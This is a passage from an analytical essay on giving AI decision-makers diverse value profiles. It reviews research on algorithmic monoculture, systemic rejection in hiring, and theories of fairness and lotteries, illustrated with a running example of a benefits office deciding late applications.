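How much models appear to disagree also depends on which cases are tested. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested 12 models from four companies on more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. On over 70,000 of them, responses diverged substantially across most of the models. Anthropic's models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Google's emotional depth, and OpenAI's and xAI's efficiency. But the researchers were looking for gaps in the companies' written rules for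 model behaviour, so when they removed near-duplicates they preferred requests that produced disagreement. They also scored how strongly each response favoured a value, so a strongly favourable response and a neutral one could count as a disagreement even if both would have led to the same approval or refusal.

A smaller study with fixed verdicts falls between the extremes. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models gave the same majority verdict on 79 of 100 moral scenarios. The 21 disputed ones included torture to stop a ticking bomb and gene editing of human embryos, which people also argue about. This is some evidence that models split on the hardest questions. When the models reasoned before answering, they agreed more on ten of the disputed scenarios and less on four. Some increase was to be expected because the researchers had selected these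 scenarios for disagreement. But Parikh found something similar without such selection. Of 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it.

Models can also reach the same verdicts as people for a narrower set of reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) asked human annotators and models to select the moral principles behind their judgments. Leading models were more alike than the annotators were, and they often chose different principles from the annotators for the same verdict. A set of models could therefore reproduce a 60–40 split among officers and still leave out many of the officers' reasons.

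Today's models have some real differences in priorities, but their decisions vary too little for them to replace a deliberate design. A designer could still use them by measuring the profiles of several companies' models, keeping those that fall within the target distribution and assigning each a share of the cases. The medical evidence suggests that such a mix would need extra profiles that put autonomy first, presumably created through instructions or further training.

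### When people delegate their own choices

Variety can also disappear when AI agents choose on behalf of individual people. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested this on matters of taste. Their first experiment used Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans had followed. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that the same person had followed, so either choice fitted that person's tastes. The researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs.

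A generic agent, with no information about the person, favoured the more popular page and so made people's choices slightly less distinctive, by 0.21 standard deviations. A personalised agent, given a short description of the person, reduced distinctiveness by only 0.08 standard deviations. But it narrowed the range of topics within each person's choices by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent.

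In the second experiment, 348 people picked films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents picked from the same lists. The generic agent's choices were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own, while the personalised agent's were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive. However, the set the personalised agent chose for each person was less varied than the person's own when measured by comparing numerical representations of the items, though about as varied in topic.

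Personalisation preserved or increased the variation between people and tended to reduce the variation within each person. That reduction is a loss for someone choosing films, because people like to try different things, but it is what a stable profile should achieve for an officer deciding on late documents. Both experiments used only OpenAI models, and choosing films is very different from judging need and deadlines, so the effects may not be the same size for the officer's decisions.

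Matz and colleagues also checked whether people with unusual tastes got unusual picks from their personalised agents. In most versions of the experiment, they were hardly more likely to get them than anyone else. The agents differed from one another, but not in the way the people did. The agents that did best had seen the person's earlier choices in the same domain. This suggests that profiles based on officers' past decisions about late documents would match those officers better than profiles based on general descriptions of their character.

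## What is lost when every decision-maker applies the same values?

A person whose application divides employers can usually find a job by applying to several of them. Suppose that 40 in 100 human employers would accept a certain applicant and 60 would refuse, because they weigh the applicant's strengths differently. If the applicant tries ten employers picked at random and each decides independently, the chance that all ten refuse is

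0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percent. If all ten use one model that gives the majority's answer, the chance is 100 percent. Systemic rejection means refusal of the same person by every decision-maker to whom that person applies. The usual worry is that it will become common under algorithmic monoculture, a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms.

An applicant whom 60 in 100 employers would accept gains in the same way. Ten independent employers would make this person six offers on average, while ten employers using the shared model would all make one. With equal numbers of both kinds of applicant, the average is five offers per person either way. But most people need only one job, and the shared model raises the 60-in-100 applicant's chance of at least one offer only from 99.99 percent to 100, while it lowers the 40-in-100 applicant's chance from 99.4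 percent to zero.

The loss outweighs the gain only because people can apply many times. If everyone could apply just once, one applicant's chance would rise from 60 percent to 100 and the other's would fall from 40 percent to zero, so the gain and the loss would be equal.

Partial monoculture does less damage. If five of the ten employers share the model and the other five decide independently, the applicant with a 40-in-100 chance of acceptance has a 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, chance of being refused by all ten. If eight share it, the chance is 36 percent.

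Employers with different fixed value profiles also give the applicant a new chance each time, so their decisions don't need to be random. Aggregate diversity, the spread of decisions across all AI decision-makers, protects the applicant.

### Rejections by one vendor's algorithms

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

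Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. About 42 percent of applications did not meet that threshold, and employers would probably have rejected most of those without human review. The company kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications.

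Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them. Bommasani and colleagues compared the rates of rejection from every position with a baseline in which each position keeps its rejection rate but decides independently, as if three random people had applied to firms X, Y and Z instead of one person applying to all three. For every number of applications, rejection from every position was significantly more common than the baseline predicts. Even if each position rejected half of its applicants, ten independent rejections would happen only about 0.1 percent of the time.

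Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4 percent figure represents about 21 of them. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers many more people. About 10 percent of those applicants, or roughly 3,600 people, got no recommendation, compared with the 6 percent expected if each position independently rejected half.

Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one employer. But very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers, so most of the excess must come from different models that used the same stored game results.

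The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through every applicable model, which gave usable results for 939 applicants and 495 models. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 models. Because nobody can apply everywhere, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one past applicant with those the person had actually faced, about 145 models on average. Under this limit, a person had to apply to 25 positions to push the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

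These figures don't show how much of the systemic rejection the shared vendor caused, because applicants also differ in how suitable they are. Suppose ten employers judge independently, but half of the applicants have an 80 percent chance of rejection at each employer and the other half have a 20 percent chance. The average rejection rate is 50 percent, yet 5.4 percent of the applicants receive ten rejections. That is more than the 4 percent in the pymetrics data, even though these employers share no algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicant quality and that this affects their finding.

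They support the baseline with a second dataset, from an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious résumés to 108 large US companies. Systemic rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. But the experimenters designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in suitability that could make one employer's rejection predict another's. Real applicants to the same companies might well have faced more systemic rejection than the baseline.

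The data are also several years old, come from a single vendor and concern classifiers trained on game results. A language model that reads an application and weighs reasons could behave quite differently. The study is therefore evidence about shared measurements more than about shared values. But the rejections were correlated even though each employer could influence its own classifier by choosing which employees to use as examples of a good hire. A hundred AI instances with different value profiles could have the same problem if they all worked from the same summary of an application.

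### One test for many opportunities

Refusal by every employer may differ morally from refusal by one, not just in its consequences. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an isolated arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but applicants have no right to a manager who pursues the company's interests efficiently. (Discrimination and broken promises are wrong for other reasons.) When many employers apply the same rule, it can shut a person out of an important part of life, which requires a justification. Arbitrary rules have none, and Creel and Hellman think that even a rule's real usefulness to employers may not be enough when the exclusion is very broad.

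They also show that accuracy often doesn't determine who should be excluded. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One algorithm finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. Each makes one mistake, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. But if every employer happens to choose the algorithm that misses Juan, he can't get a job anywhere, although he is as qualified as the nine who can.

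Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, base a broader argument on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, which are decision points that people must get through to reach other opportunities. Fishkin discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's imaginary society, in which warriors have all the wealth and esteem and a competition at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Equal training for all children would make the competition fairer, but a gifted scribe or craftsperson would still have no way to succeed.

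Jain and colleagues assess a bottleneck by its severity and its legitimacy. Severity depends on the range of people and opportunities affected (pervasiveness) and on where the bottleneck falls between a weak preference and an absolute bar (strictness). Legitimacy is how well justified the criterion behind it is. They hold that a severe bottleneck is a reason to act even if the criterion is legitimate. For example, one office could reasonably put deadlines first. But if the offices that handle benefits, housing and business licences all did so through the same model, a person who struggles with paperwork could lose access to all three.

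Jain and colleagues value variety in an opportunity system's algorithms, criteria, procedures or decision-makers only as a means. They consider it necessary only that many different kinds of people have several chances at things they value. They imagine a rich society in which a single algorithm gives 99 percent of people a good life and leaves out a different 1 percent each year. This society has only one decision-maker and one criterion, but it has no severe bottleneck.

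If this argument is right, a hundred value profiles that all approve the same people achieve nothing, and one generous profile might be enough. The argument also gives little reason to copy the proportions of views found among humans. For someone who applies ten times, the risk of systemic rejection falls below 1 percent once about 37 percent of decision-makers would accept. If only 10 percent would accept, the risk is 35 percent. A designer who cared only about preventing systemic rejection would therefore give rare but reasonable views more than their human share. Matching the human distribution needs another justification, such as fair representation of the people whose judgment the AI replaces.

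### Does diversity leave fewer people out?

The calculation with ten employers assumes that each employer hires everyone it finds acceptable. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that diverse algorithms then lead to more hires only because this assumption creates more jobs. Real employers have a limited number of vacancies. When one employer hires the top candidate, the next employer moves on to the runner-up, even if both use the same ranking. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether employers use identical or diverse algorithms.

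Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person, so one candidate is left without a job. Firm 1 chooses first. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C comes last in two of them. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C is left out in 12 of them. When every ranking is equally likely, C's risk of being left out is one in three in both systems.

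Separate algorithms change who is left out. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, C, B and Firm 2 ranks them B, C, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so C has no job despite coming second on both lists. Under a shared ranking, second place would have guaranteed C a job. Diversity can therefore hurt candidates whom every employer likes fairly well and help those whom a few employers like very much.

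Another worry is that a single biased algorithm could shut out a whole social group. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the risk depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If every available algorithm places some group at the very bottom, a shared one is sure to exclude a group, while a mix might not. If none of them does, a shared ranking can't exclude an entire group, but a mix of rankings still could. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when all outcomes come from one ranking. The pymetrics data give this some support. A common US test treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. Bommasani and colleagues found no such gap between racial groups when they pooled all positions, but about 11 percent of positions showed a significant one for Black applicants, so an auditor of many different models has to check each of them.

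Hedden and Raghavan's reply also limits what the pymetrics study shows about unemployment. They argue that being considered is worth little unless it changes who gets the job, and a recommendation only gets an applicant considered by a human.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply is most convincing where one person's success takes a place from someone else. They extend it to college admissions and, as a first approximation, to lending, because lenders have a limited amount to lend. The reply seems weaker for loans than for jobs, because a lender that finds too few acceptable borrowers can invest its money elsewhere. If lenders share a model that rejects a whole class of borrowers, they might make fewer loans in total. Hedden and Raghavan accept that film awards are different, since every jury can choose the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

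A benefit that the law grants to everyone who qualifies has no fixed number of places. If a uniform model puts the deadline first and refuses all 100 people whose document was late, nobody else receives the benefit instead. Medical advice is usually similar, because advising one patient to decline surgery doesn't oblige a doctor to recommend it to another. A benefit with a capped budget is more like a job, since refusing one applicant leaves room for another.

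But someone who applies for a benefit often has only one office to apply to, so the arithmetic of repeated applications doesn't apply. Diversity can then either reduce or increase approvals. In the example of the late document, fixed profiles approve 60 of the 100 copies, and a uniform model that follows the majority approves all 100. Fixed profiles approve more people than the uniform model only in cases that most officers would refuse.

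The argument from systemic rejection therefore applies only when the number of places isn't fixed and people can try several decision-makers. Medical second opinions meet both conditions, and loans probably do to some extent. Hiring usually meets only the second, and many public benefits meet only the first.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Even if the same number of people get jobs, sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of the people hired. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model that Raghavan published with Jon Kleinberg in 2021. Two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. The candidates have a true ranking that the firms can't see. Each firm can use its own algorithm, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's, or a shared one that is somewhat more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under plausible assumptions, the shared algorithm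 can be accurate enough that each firm prefers it whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own algorithms.

In an invented example of how this can happen, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The chance that an algorithm produces a given ranking is multiplied by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. The factor is 0.5 for the firms' own algorithms, which put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and 0.46 for the shared one, which does so 60 percent of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

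| | Other firm uses its own algorithm | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own algorithm | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The higher number in each column is in the bottom row, so both firms choose the shared algorithm and get 1.236 each. If both had used their own algorithms, they would have got 1.241 each. The firm that hires first benefits from the shared algorithm, with an average hire worth 1.47 instead of 1.43. The other firm loses more, getting 1.00 instead of 1.05, because it has to take the runner-up from a ranking whose mistakes have already affected the first hire. Its own algorithm would have ranked the two remaining candidates independently.

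The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and Hedden and Raghavan describe the gap in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model as modest. A model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg gives a larger effect. With many firms and independent algorithms, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100 percent, provided that very large errors are rare enough. Peng and Garg also found that sharing an algorithm benefits successful candidates, who can each work for their favourite firm because every firm makes offers to the same people.

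Hedden and Raghavan doubt that real decision-makers are as independent as these models assume. Hiring managers share biases, such as a preference for attractive people, and companies train algorithms on overlapping data. Language models from different companies tend to agree, as the previous section showed. A shared algorithm could also combine information from many separate algorithms, though this may be impractical.

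Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm may stop everyone from learning. Suppose that people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option does badly at first by chance, they may abandon it and never find out that it is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, this failure is less likely if several groups keep separate records than if everyone shares one, because at least one group will probably stay with the better option. They note that real platforms reduce the problem by deliberately trying uncertain options.

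### Errors and disagreements about values

The arguments about quality assume there is a correct ranking. In the example with two firms, the candidates' values of 2, 1 and 0 are facts, and separate algorithms help because they make different mistakes. If 60 employers prefer experience and 40 prefer potential, neither group has to be mistaken, and combining their judgments doesn't bring anyone closer to a true ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result therefore doesn't support giving AI decision-makers different values.

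A related loss can occur whether or not there is a correct ranking of candidates. Suppose that 50 experienced and 50 promising candidates compete for 50 jobs at 50 employers, of whom 30 prefer experience and 20 prefer potential. If all the employers use a model that puts experience first, the experienced candidates get every job. If each employer uses a model with its own priorities, 30 experienced and 20 promising candidates get jobs. Fifty people are unemployed in both cases, as Hedden and Raghavan would expect. But with the shared model, 20 employers get someone they wouldn't have chosen, and all the unemployed are from the promising group. Whether the mixed outcome is also fairer to the candidates depends on how strong their claims to the jobs are.

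Creel and Hellman's example of Juan also assumes a correct answer, because he is qualified. Their main argument doesn't need that assumption, since they think broad exclusion requires a justification even when the algorithm serves its purpose well. They also note that there are many kinds of good employee, and a difference over which kind to hire is closer to a disagreement about values than to an error. The bottleneck argument applies to values unchanged, because one can judge how severely a criterion limits people without deciding whether it is the right one. Hedden and Raghavan's counting argument also applies, because it holds for any rankings, and it weakens the case for diverse values wherever the number of places is fixed.

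The argument about learning carries over in part. If every office refuses late applications, nobody finds out how many of those applicants had honest excuses, or whether leniency leads more people to miss the deadline. These are questions of fact, but the answers could change how much weight reasonable officers give to deadlines. If some profiles approved late applications and the offices tracked what happened afterwards, their ordinary decisions would produce the evidence.

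Some independence in checking the facts is useful even when AI decision-makers have diverse values. Sharing the most accurate account of the facts would remove differences that come only from error, but a shared account can also be wrong. If it wrongly states that an applicant was dismissed for theft, an employer that values experience and an employer that values potential will both reject the applicant, despite their different values.

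## When is it unfair for identical applicants to get different answers?

Two neighbours each send in the late-document application from the earlier example, with the same excuse. An instance that puts need first approves one, and an instance that puts the deadline first refuses the other. The refused neighbour can complain that the office hasn't treated like cases alike. Whether the complaint is justified depends on what the office should have kept the same.

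### Four readings of "like cases alike"

In research on algorithmic fairness, individual fairness is the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that it is often hard to define which people count as similar. Identical applicants are similar under any definition, but it is still unclear which part of their treatment has to match.

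On the same-outcome reading, the office must approve both neighbours or refuse both. On the same-chance reading, both neighbours must have the same chance of approval before the office decides. On a third reading, each decision-maker must apply one rule, so that it would give both neighbours the same answer. The strictest version of this reading requires all decision-makers to apply the same rule, so that it makes no difference which one gets the application.

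| System | Same outcome | Same chance | Same rule within each decision-maker | Same rule across decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One uniform model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh sampling | No | Yes | Only if a random draw counts as a rule | Only if a random draw counts as a rule |
| 100 instances with fixed profiles | No | Only with random assignment | Yes | No |
| Majority vote of one permanent panel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

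Whether a random draw counts as a rule depends partly on how "rule" is defined. Creel and Hellman point out that an algorithm with a random step is still reproducible at a higher level of abstraction. In that sense, "Approve late applications with a 60 percent chance" is a rule that every instance can follow, but an applicant can't learn from it how the office views lateness.

With fixed profiles, equal chances have to come from how the office assigns applications. If it assigns them at random, each neighbour has a 60 percent chance beforehand. If it assigns them by postcode and a boundary runs between the two houses, one neighbour is certain to succeed and the other to fail. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that if every firm's hiring algorithm is deterministic and the order in which firms hire is settled, each candidate's chance is either 0 or 1, however much the algorithms differ. The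 neighbours might not know which instance serves their postcode, so each could still reasonably expect a 60 percent chance. But this is a weaker kind of equality, because anyone who knew the profiles could predict both answers.

The uniform model passes on all four readings, whichever way it decides, but it can pass and still be wrong. Creel and Hellman observe that if an algorithm wrongly rejects one person, treating like cases alike means wrongly rejecting everyone like that person too. An office that refuses all 100 late applicants is consistent, even if it should have accepted them.

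Creel and Hellman also draw on the legal scholar Peter Westen, who argued that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets are alike to a widget factory but not to a men's basketball team. So value profiles can differ on which cases count as alike. If a late applicant and a punctual one are equally needy, an instance that puts need first treats their cases as alike and approves both, while an instance that puts the deadline first treats the lateness as an important difference. Each is consistent by its own standard. This defence doesn't work for the two neighbours, because their cases are alike under every profile.

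### Claims and lotteries

The best-known defence of equal chances comes from the philosopher John Broome, who asked in *Selecting people randomly* (1984) when fairness requires a random choice among people who can't all have a good. His theory is about claims. A person has a claim to a good if someone owes it to them, for example because of need, merit or a promise, and not merely because giving it to them would do some good overall.

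Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, explain the idea with two patients who need the same kidney, have waited equally long and are alike in every other relevant way. If the hospital simply gives the kidney to one of them, it overrides the other's equal claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome regards as a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim and the next best thing to the kidney itself. If only benefits mattered, the hospital could add them up and compare them, and it would then owe the losing patient nothing more, but a claim persists even when nobody satisfies it.

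Broome's kind of fairness is purely comparative. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* emphasises that equal claims call for equal treatment, so it would be perfectly fair if neither patient got the kidney. A lottery is only second-best, because one patient still gets the kidney and the other doesn't. It makes sense when wasting the good would be worse than this unfairness. Piller gives the example of two siblings who want different family outings and reject a lottery because each would rather stay at home than see the other win. On Broome's theory, they have a valid point about fairness.

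But other considerations can outweigh fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway.

The late-document benefit is different from a kidney because it isn't scarce. If the law funds everyone who qualifies, the office can approve all 100 applications. Approving all of them or refusing all of them would be perfectly fair in Broome's sense, and approving 60 by chance would be less fair than either. Broome's theory therefore supports neither fresh sampling nor fixed profiles when a benefit has no cap. Piller adds that when we can satisfy either all of a set of equal claims or none, we ought to satisfy them all, though for a reason other than fairness. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, gives equal chances even less importance. He argues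 that any fairness a lottery contributes matters only after fairness in the outcome, so it can never compensate for a less fair outcome.

If the budget covers only 60 of the 100 applicants, the theory does support a lottery. Randomly assigning the applicants to 60 approving and 40 refusing instances then gives each of them the same chance as a draw for 60 places. But this works only because the number of approving instances happens to equal the number of places. If 70 instances approved, the office would run out of money.

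The late applicants may also have no claim at all. In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) distinguish claims that depend on a comparison with other people from absolute claims, which do not. In their example, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. Paying them 10 and 30, or 5 and 15, would be proportional to the debts. But Romeo owes each man the full amount whatever the other gets, so any shortfall is unfair to that man in absolute terms.

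An officer who approves the late application may think that the law owes the applicant the benefit in this absolute sense. If that is right, a refusal wrongs the applicant, even if they had a good chance of approval. An officer who refuses thinks that the missed deadline defeats the claim, in which case there is no reason to hold a lottery. The 60 percent figure is the share of the 100 officers who accept the claim, not a measure of its strength, and none of them need think that the office owes this person a 60 percent chance.

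### When one claim is stronger

Broome extends his argument to unequal claims. He finds it implausible that people with equal claims should get equal chances while someone with a slightly weaker claim should get none. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim.

Jain, Creel and Wilson turn this into two conditions for a fair allocation of scarce goods. A stronger claim must bring a greater chance, and every claim must bring some chance. If cᵢ is the strength of person i's claim and wᵢ is that person's chance in a given round of the draw, then for everyone still waiting:

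if cᵢ > cⱼ, then wᵢ > wⱼ

if cᵢ > 0, then wᵢ > 0

A lottery that sets wᵢ to cᵢ divided by the sum of all remaining claims meets both conditions. If three people have claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their chances of getting a single place are 45, 30 and 25 percent. If there are two places and the second draw is between the two people left, their overall chances are about 79, 65 and 56 percent. These are no longer proportional to the claims, but the conditions still hold in each round. Picking the strongest claims fails both conditions because everyone below the cut-off has no chance. An unweighted lottery fails the first condition.

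*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) discusses the use of lotteries of this sort in settings such as research funding, where reviewers' scores determine each applicant's probability of selection. Supporters argue that the lotteries make decisions near the funding line less arbitrary. The paper proposes a version in which a small change in a score can't cause a large change in an applicant's chances.

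Randomly assigning applicants to a population of fixed profiles works a little like a weighted lottery. If 60 of the 100 profiles accept an ordinary excuse and 75 accept a hospital stay, the applicant with the better excuse has a better chance. But the resemblance is rough, because an applicant whose excuse no profile accepts has no chance, even if the claim has some merit. Two excuses of slightly different strength also have the same chance if the same profiles accept both.

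Jain, Creel and Wilson's second argument for randomness is that predictions of people's claims are often wrong. In a standard dataset for predicting income, 95 percent of people have recorded characteristics that occur among both high and low earners, so an algorithm that uses only those characteristics can't distinguish the two groups. Always choosing the people with the highest predictions means making the same mistakes every time. This is a good reason to randomise when the facts are uncertain, but it doesn't apply to the late document, where the officers can agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer.

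Hedden and Raghavan doubt that unequal claims call for a lottery at all. They point out that Broome gives little argument for weighted lotteries beyond saying that the alternative is implausible. Perhaps fairness requires giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. One objection is that the same people would then win every time. They reply that if claims depend partly on need, getting the good once usually weakens a person's claim to it the next time.

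They also argue that even if Broome is right, a system that gives everyone an intermediate chance isn't necessarily fairer than one that gives some people certainty and others no chance. Suppose the fair chances for two candidates are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the job to the stronger candidate outright means chances of 1 and 0, which are 0.1 away from the fair chances in total variation distance. A coin toss is farther away, at 0.4.

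But the result depends on how unequal the claims are. If the fair chances are 0.6 and 0.4, the coin toss is 0.1 away from them and the outright choice is 0.4 away. The two are equally far away when the fair chances are 0.75 and 0.25, so the coin toss is closer unless one claim is more than three times as strong as the other. Identical applicants have equal claims, so Hedden and Raghavan's reply fails in their case.

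### One arbitrary refusal and many

Even without a theory of claims, the refused neighbour could object that the decision was arbitrary. Creel and Hellman consider several meanings of "arbitrary". One is "unpredictable", but people have a right to predictable treatment only in special circumstances, such as when someone has made them a promise. Another is "not governed by a rule", but an algorithm always follows a rule.

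The most plausible meaning is that the decision was unreasonable. For Creel and Hellman, an employer's decision is unreasonable when the selection method serves the employer's aims badly, and they don't count that in itself as a wrong to applicants. They say the same about the complaint that like cases got different answers. If a widget factory's algorithm picks one skilled worker and passes over another who is equally skilled, the factory has a worse algorithm than it could have, but it hasn't wronged the worker it passed over.

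This argument is about fields without set criteria, mainly hiring and lending. Creel and Hellman make an exception for criminal justice, where so much is at stake that the decision-maker has a duty to be accurate. A benefits office seems closer to criminal justice, because the law sets the criteria, people rely on them when they apply, and the office exists to serve applicants. The neighbour therefore has a stronger complaint against the office than a job applicant would have against a single eccentric employer.

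Systemic rejection, in which many decision-makers refuse the same person, needs a justification that a single refusal does not. Creel and Hellman argue that the seriousness of the harm depends on how many decision-makers share the rule and how important the opportunity is.

Perfect consistency can cause this harm. Lenders that all use one model treat like cases alike, but they also all turn away the same borrowers. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend disrupting the uniformity instead of trying to find and remove every arbitrary criterion. They prefer to keep a set of classifiers that perform about equally well and pick one at random for each decision. Two identical applicants may then get different answers, a drawback Creel and Hellman consider worth accepting in hiring and lending. Different answers are harder to justify for a benefit with only one office to apply to.

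### A draw over values

Creel and Hellman consider the objection that a lottery refuses people for no reason and so fails to take their interests seriously. They answer that there can be a good reason to hold a lottery, such as a belief that it is the fairest procedure. They also see an advantage in randomly choosing a classifier instead of randomly choosing the answer itself. The successful candidate is then chosen because a particular classifier rated that person highly.

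Fixed profiles with random assignment work in much the same way. The office tells the refused neighbour that everyone has to meet the same deadline. This is only part of the explanation, because the approved neighbour missed the deadline too. Their outcomes differ only because of the draw. In a lottery for places, the office can tell the losers that their claims were as good as the winners' but there weren't enough places. When the draw is over values, the office instead tells them that their applications weren't good enough, although 60 of its 100 instances would have disagreed.

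Another difference from Creel and Hellman's proposal is that their classifiers share an aim and value profiles don't, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily give the refused neighbour a different answer.

Still, a partial reason is more useful to an applicant than the result of a coin toss. Creel and Hellman write that explanations help expose improper grounds such as race, let people correct false information, and show people what to improve. The neighbour who learns that the deadline was decisive can check whether the office recorded the right date. The reason is less reliable as guidance for next time, because another instance might give more weight to something else. To be honest with applicants, the office would have to give them the instance's reason and also tell them that other instances would have rejected that reason.

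Courts that assign cases to judges at random face a similar problem. The losing party gets reasons from a randomly chosen judge, and a different judge might have found those reasons unconvincing. But random assignment also stops a wealthy or well-connected party from choosing the judge. Saunders makes a similar argument in *The Equality of Lotteries*, that when people have equal claims, a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences.

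Someone can accept random assignment and still object to large differences between judges. *Refugee Roulette* objects to those differences in asylum cases, and giving every applicant in Miami the same chance of drawing the lenient judge wouldn't answer the objection. A busy court can hardly avoid some disagreement among its judges, but an AI office could use one profile for every case. If it uses several, it has to justify the disagreement between them as well as the random assignment.

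### What people think of random answers

Philosophers tend to like lotteries more than the public does. Saunders mentions the considerable outcry when Brighton and Hove, in England, used one to allocate school places. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, studied what people think should happen when two equally good AI models disagree about the same person, which is closer to the question here.

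They analysed responses from 358 adults in the United States. Each participant read an explanation of how models that are equally good can make different mistakes, passed a comprehension check and then considered one of eight tasks. The tasks included detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits, putting employees on probation and upgrading airline passengers. The researchers had used a preliminary survey of 199 people to help choose tasks that varied in how much was at stake, how uncertain the right answer was, and whether the decision gave a reward or a punishment.

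Participants rated the fairness of the AI system before and after learning that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but disagreed with the first in some cases. Overall, their ratings didn't change significantly. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of the system's decisions fell by about 0.12, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by about 0.13.

They had much stronger views about what to do when the models disagreed. Each participant made eight choices between pairs of methods, drawn at random from up to six: let a human expert decide, train a more complex model, give the person the good outcome, give the person the bad outcome, keep using the original model, or choose the outcome randomly. Some methods came with a small cost, such as $5 on the price of an airline ticket. Participants with no preferences would have picked each method half the time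 it appeared. They picked the human expert 79.5 percent of the time and the random choice 27.9 percent of the time. The random choice was significantly less popular than every other method except giving the person the bad outcome.

Opinion also depended on the task. The preference for a human expert was stronger when more was at stake, and random choice was about 11 percentage points more popular for rewards than for punishments. Before seeing the list of methods, participants described in their own words how to handle disagreements. They often suggested a random choice for airline upgrades, which fits Broome's theory fairly well because upgrades are scarce and many passengers have roughly equal claims to them. More than 80 percent suggested a human for tumour detection, job probation and access to preventative health care.

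These results are a reason to be wary of fresh sampling, but they don't directly measure how people would react to differences in values. Participants considered equally accurate models, and some of the tasks, such as finding tumours, have right answers that a human expert might know. If the late-document case went to a human, the answer would depend on which of the 100 officers received it. Participants who chose the human expert may not have considered this.

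Participants also usually preferred keeping the original model to choosing randomly. Meyer and colleagues find this puzzling, because the two are mathematically equivalent for someone who deals with the system only once. They suggest that people may be imagining repeated encounters, or may value the accountability and predictability of a model that always gives the same answer. Instances with fixed profiles would offer some of that predictability, but an applicant's answer would still depend on a random draw, and we can't tell from the survey which of these people would care about more.

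## Should a value profile belong to a user, an operator, an instance or a case?

People can predict a fixed value profile only if they keep dealing with whatever it belongs to. This unit of stability can be a user, an operator (the organisation that deploys a model to make or advise on decisions), an instance or a single case. It determines whether the two neighbours with late documents get the same answer, and whom the one who is refused can hold responsible. It also affects how closely the decisions match the human 60–40 split.

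### Users who are affected by the decision

A user may be the person the advice affects, like a patient who asks an assistant whether to have an operation, or may be deciding about somebody else, like a caseworker who asks whether to approve an application.

If the profile belongs to the patient, they get advice based on the same priorities in every conversation. Two patients with the same chart may get different advice, and whether that is a problem depends on where their profiles come from. A designer can fit a profile to the patient's own values or draw one at random from the target distribution. If one patient dreads a long recovery and the other wants every chance of a longer life, fitted profiles give them different advice for a reason both could accept. With random profiles, any difference in advice is due to chance rather than to the patients' values.

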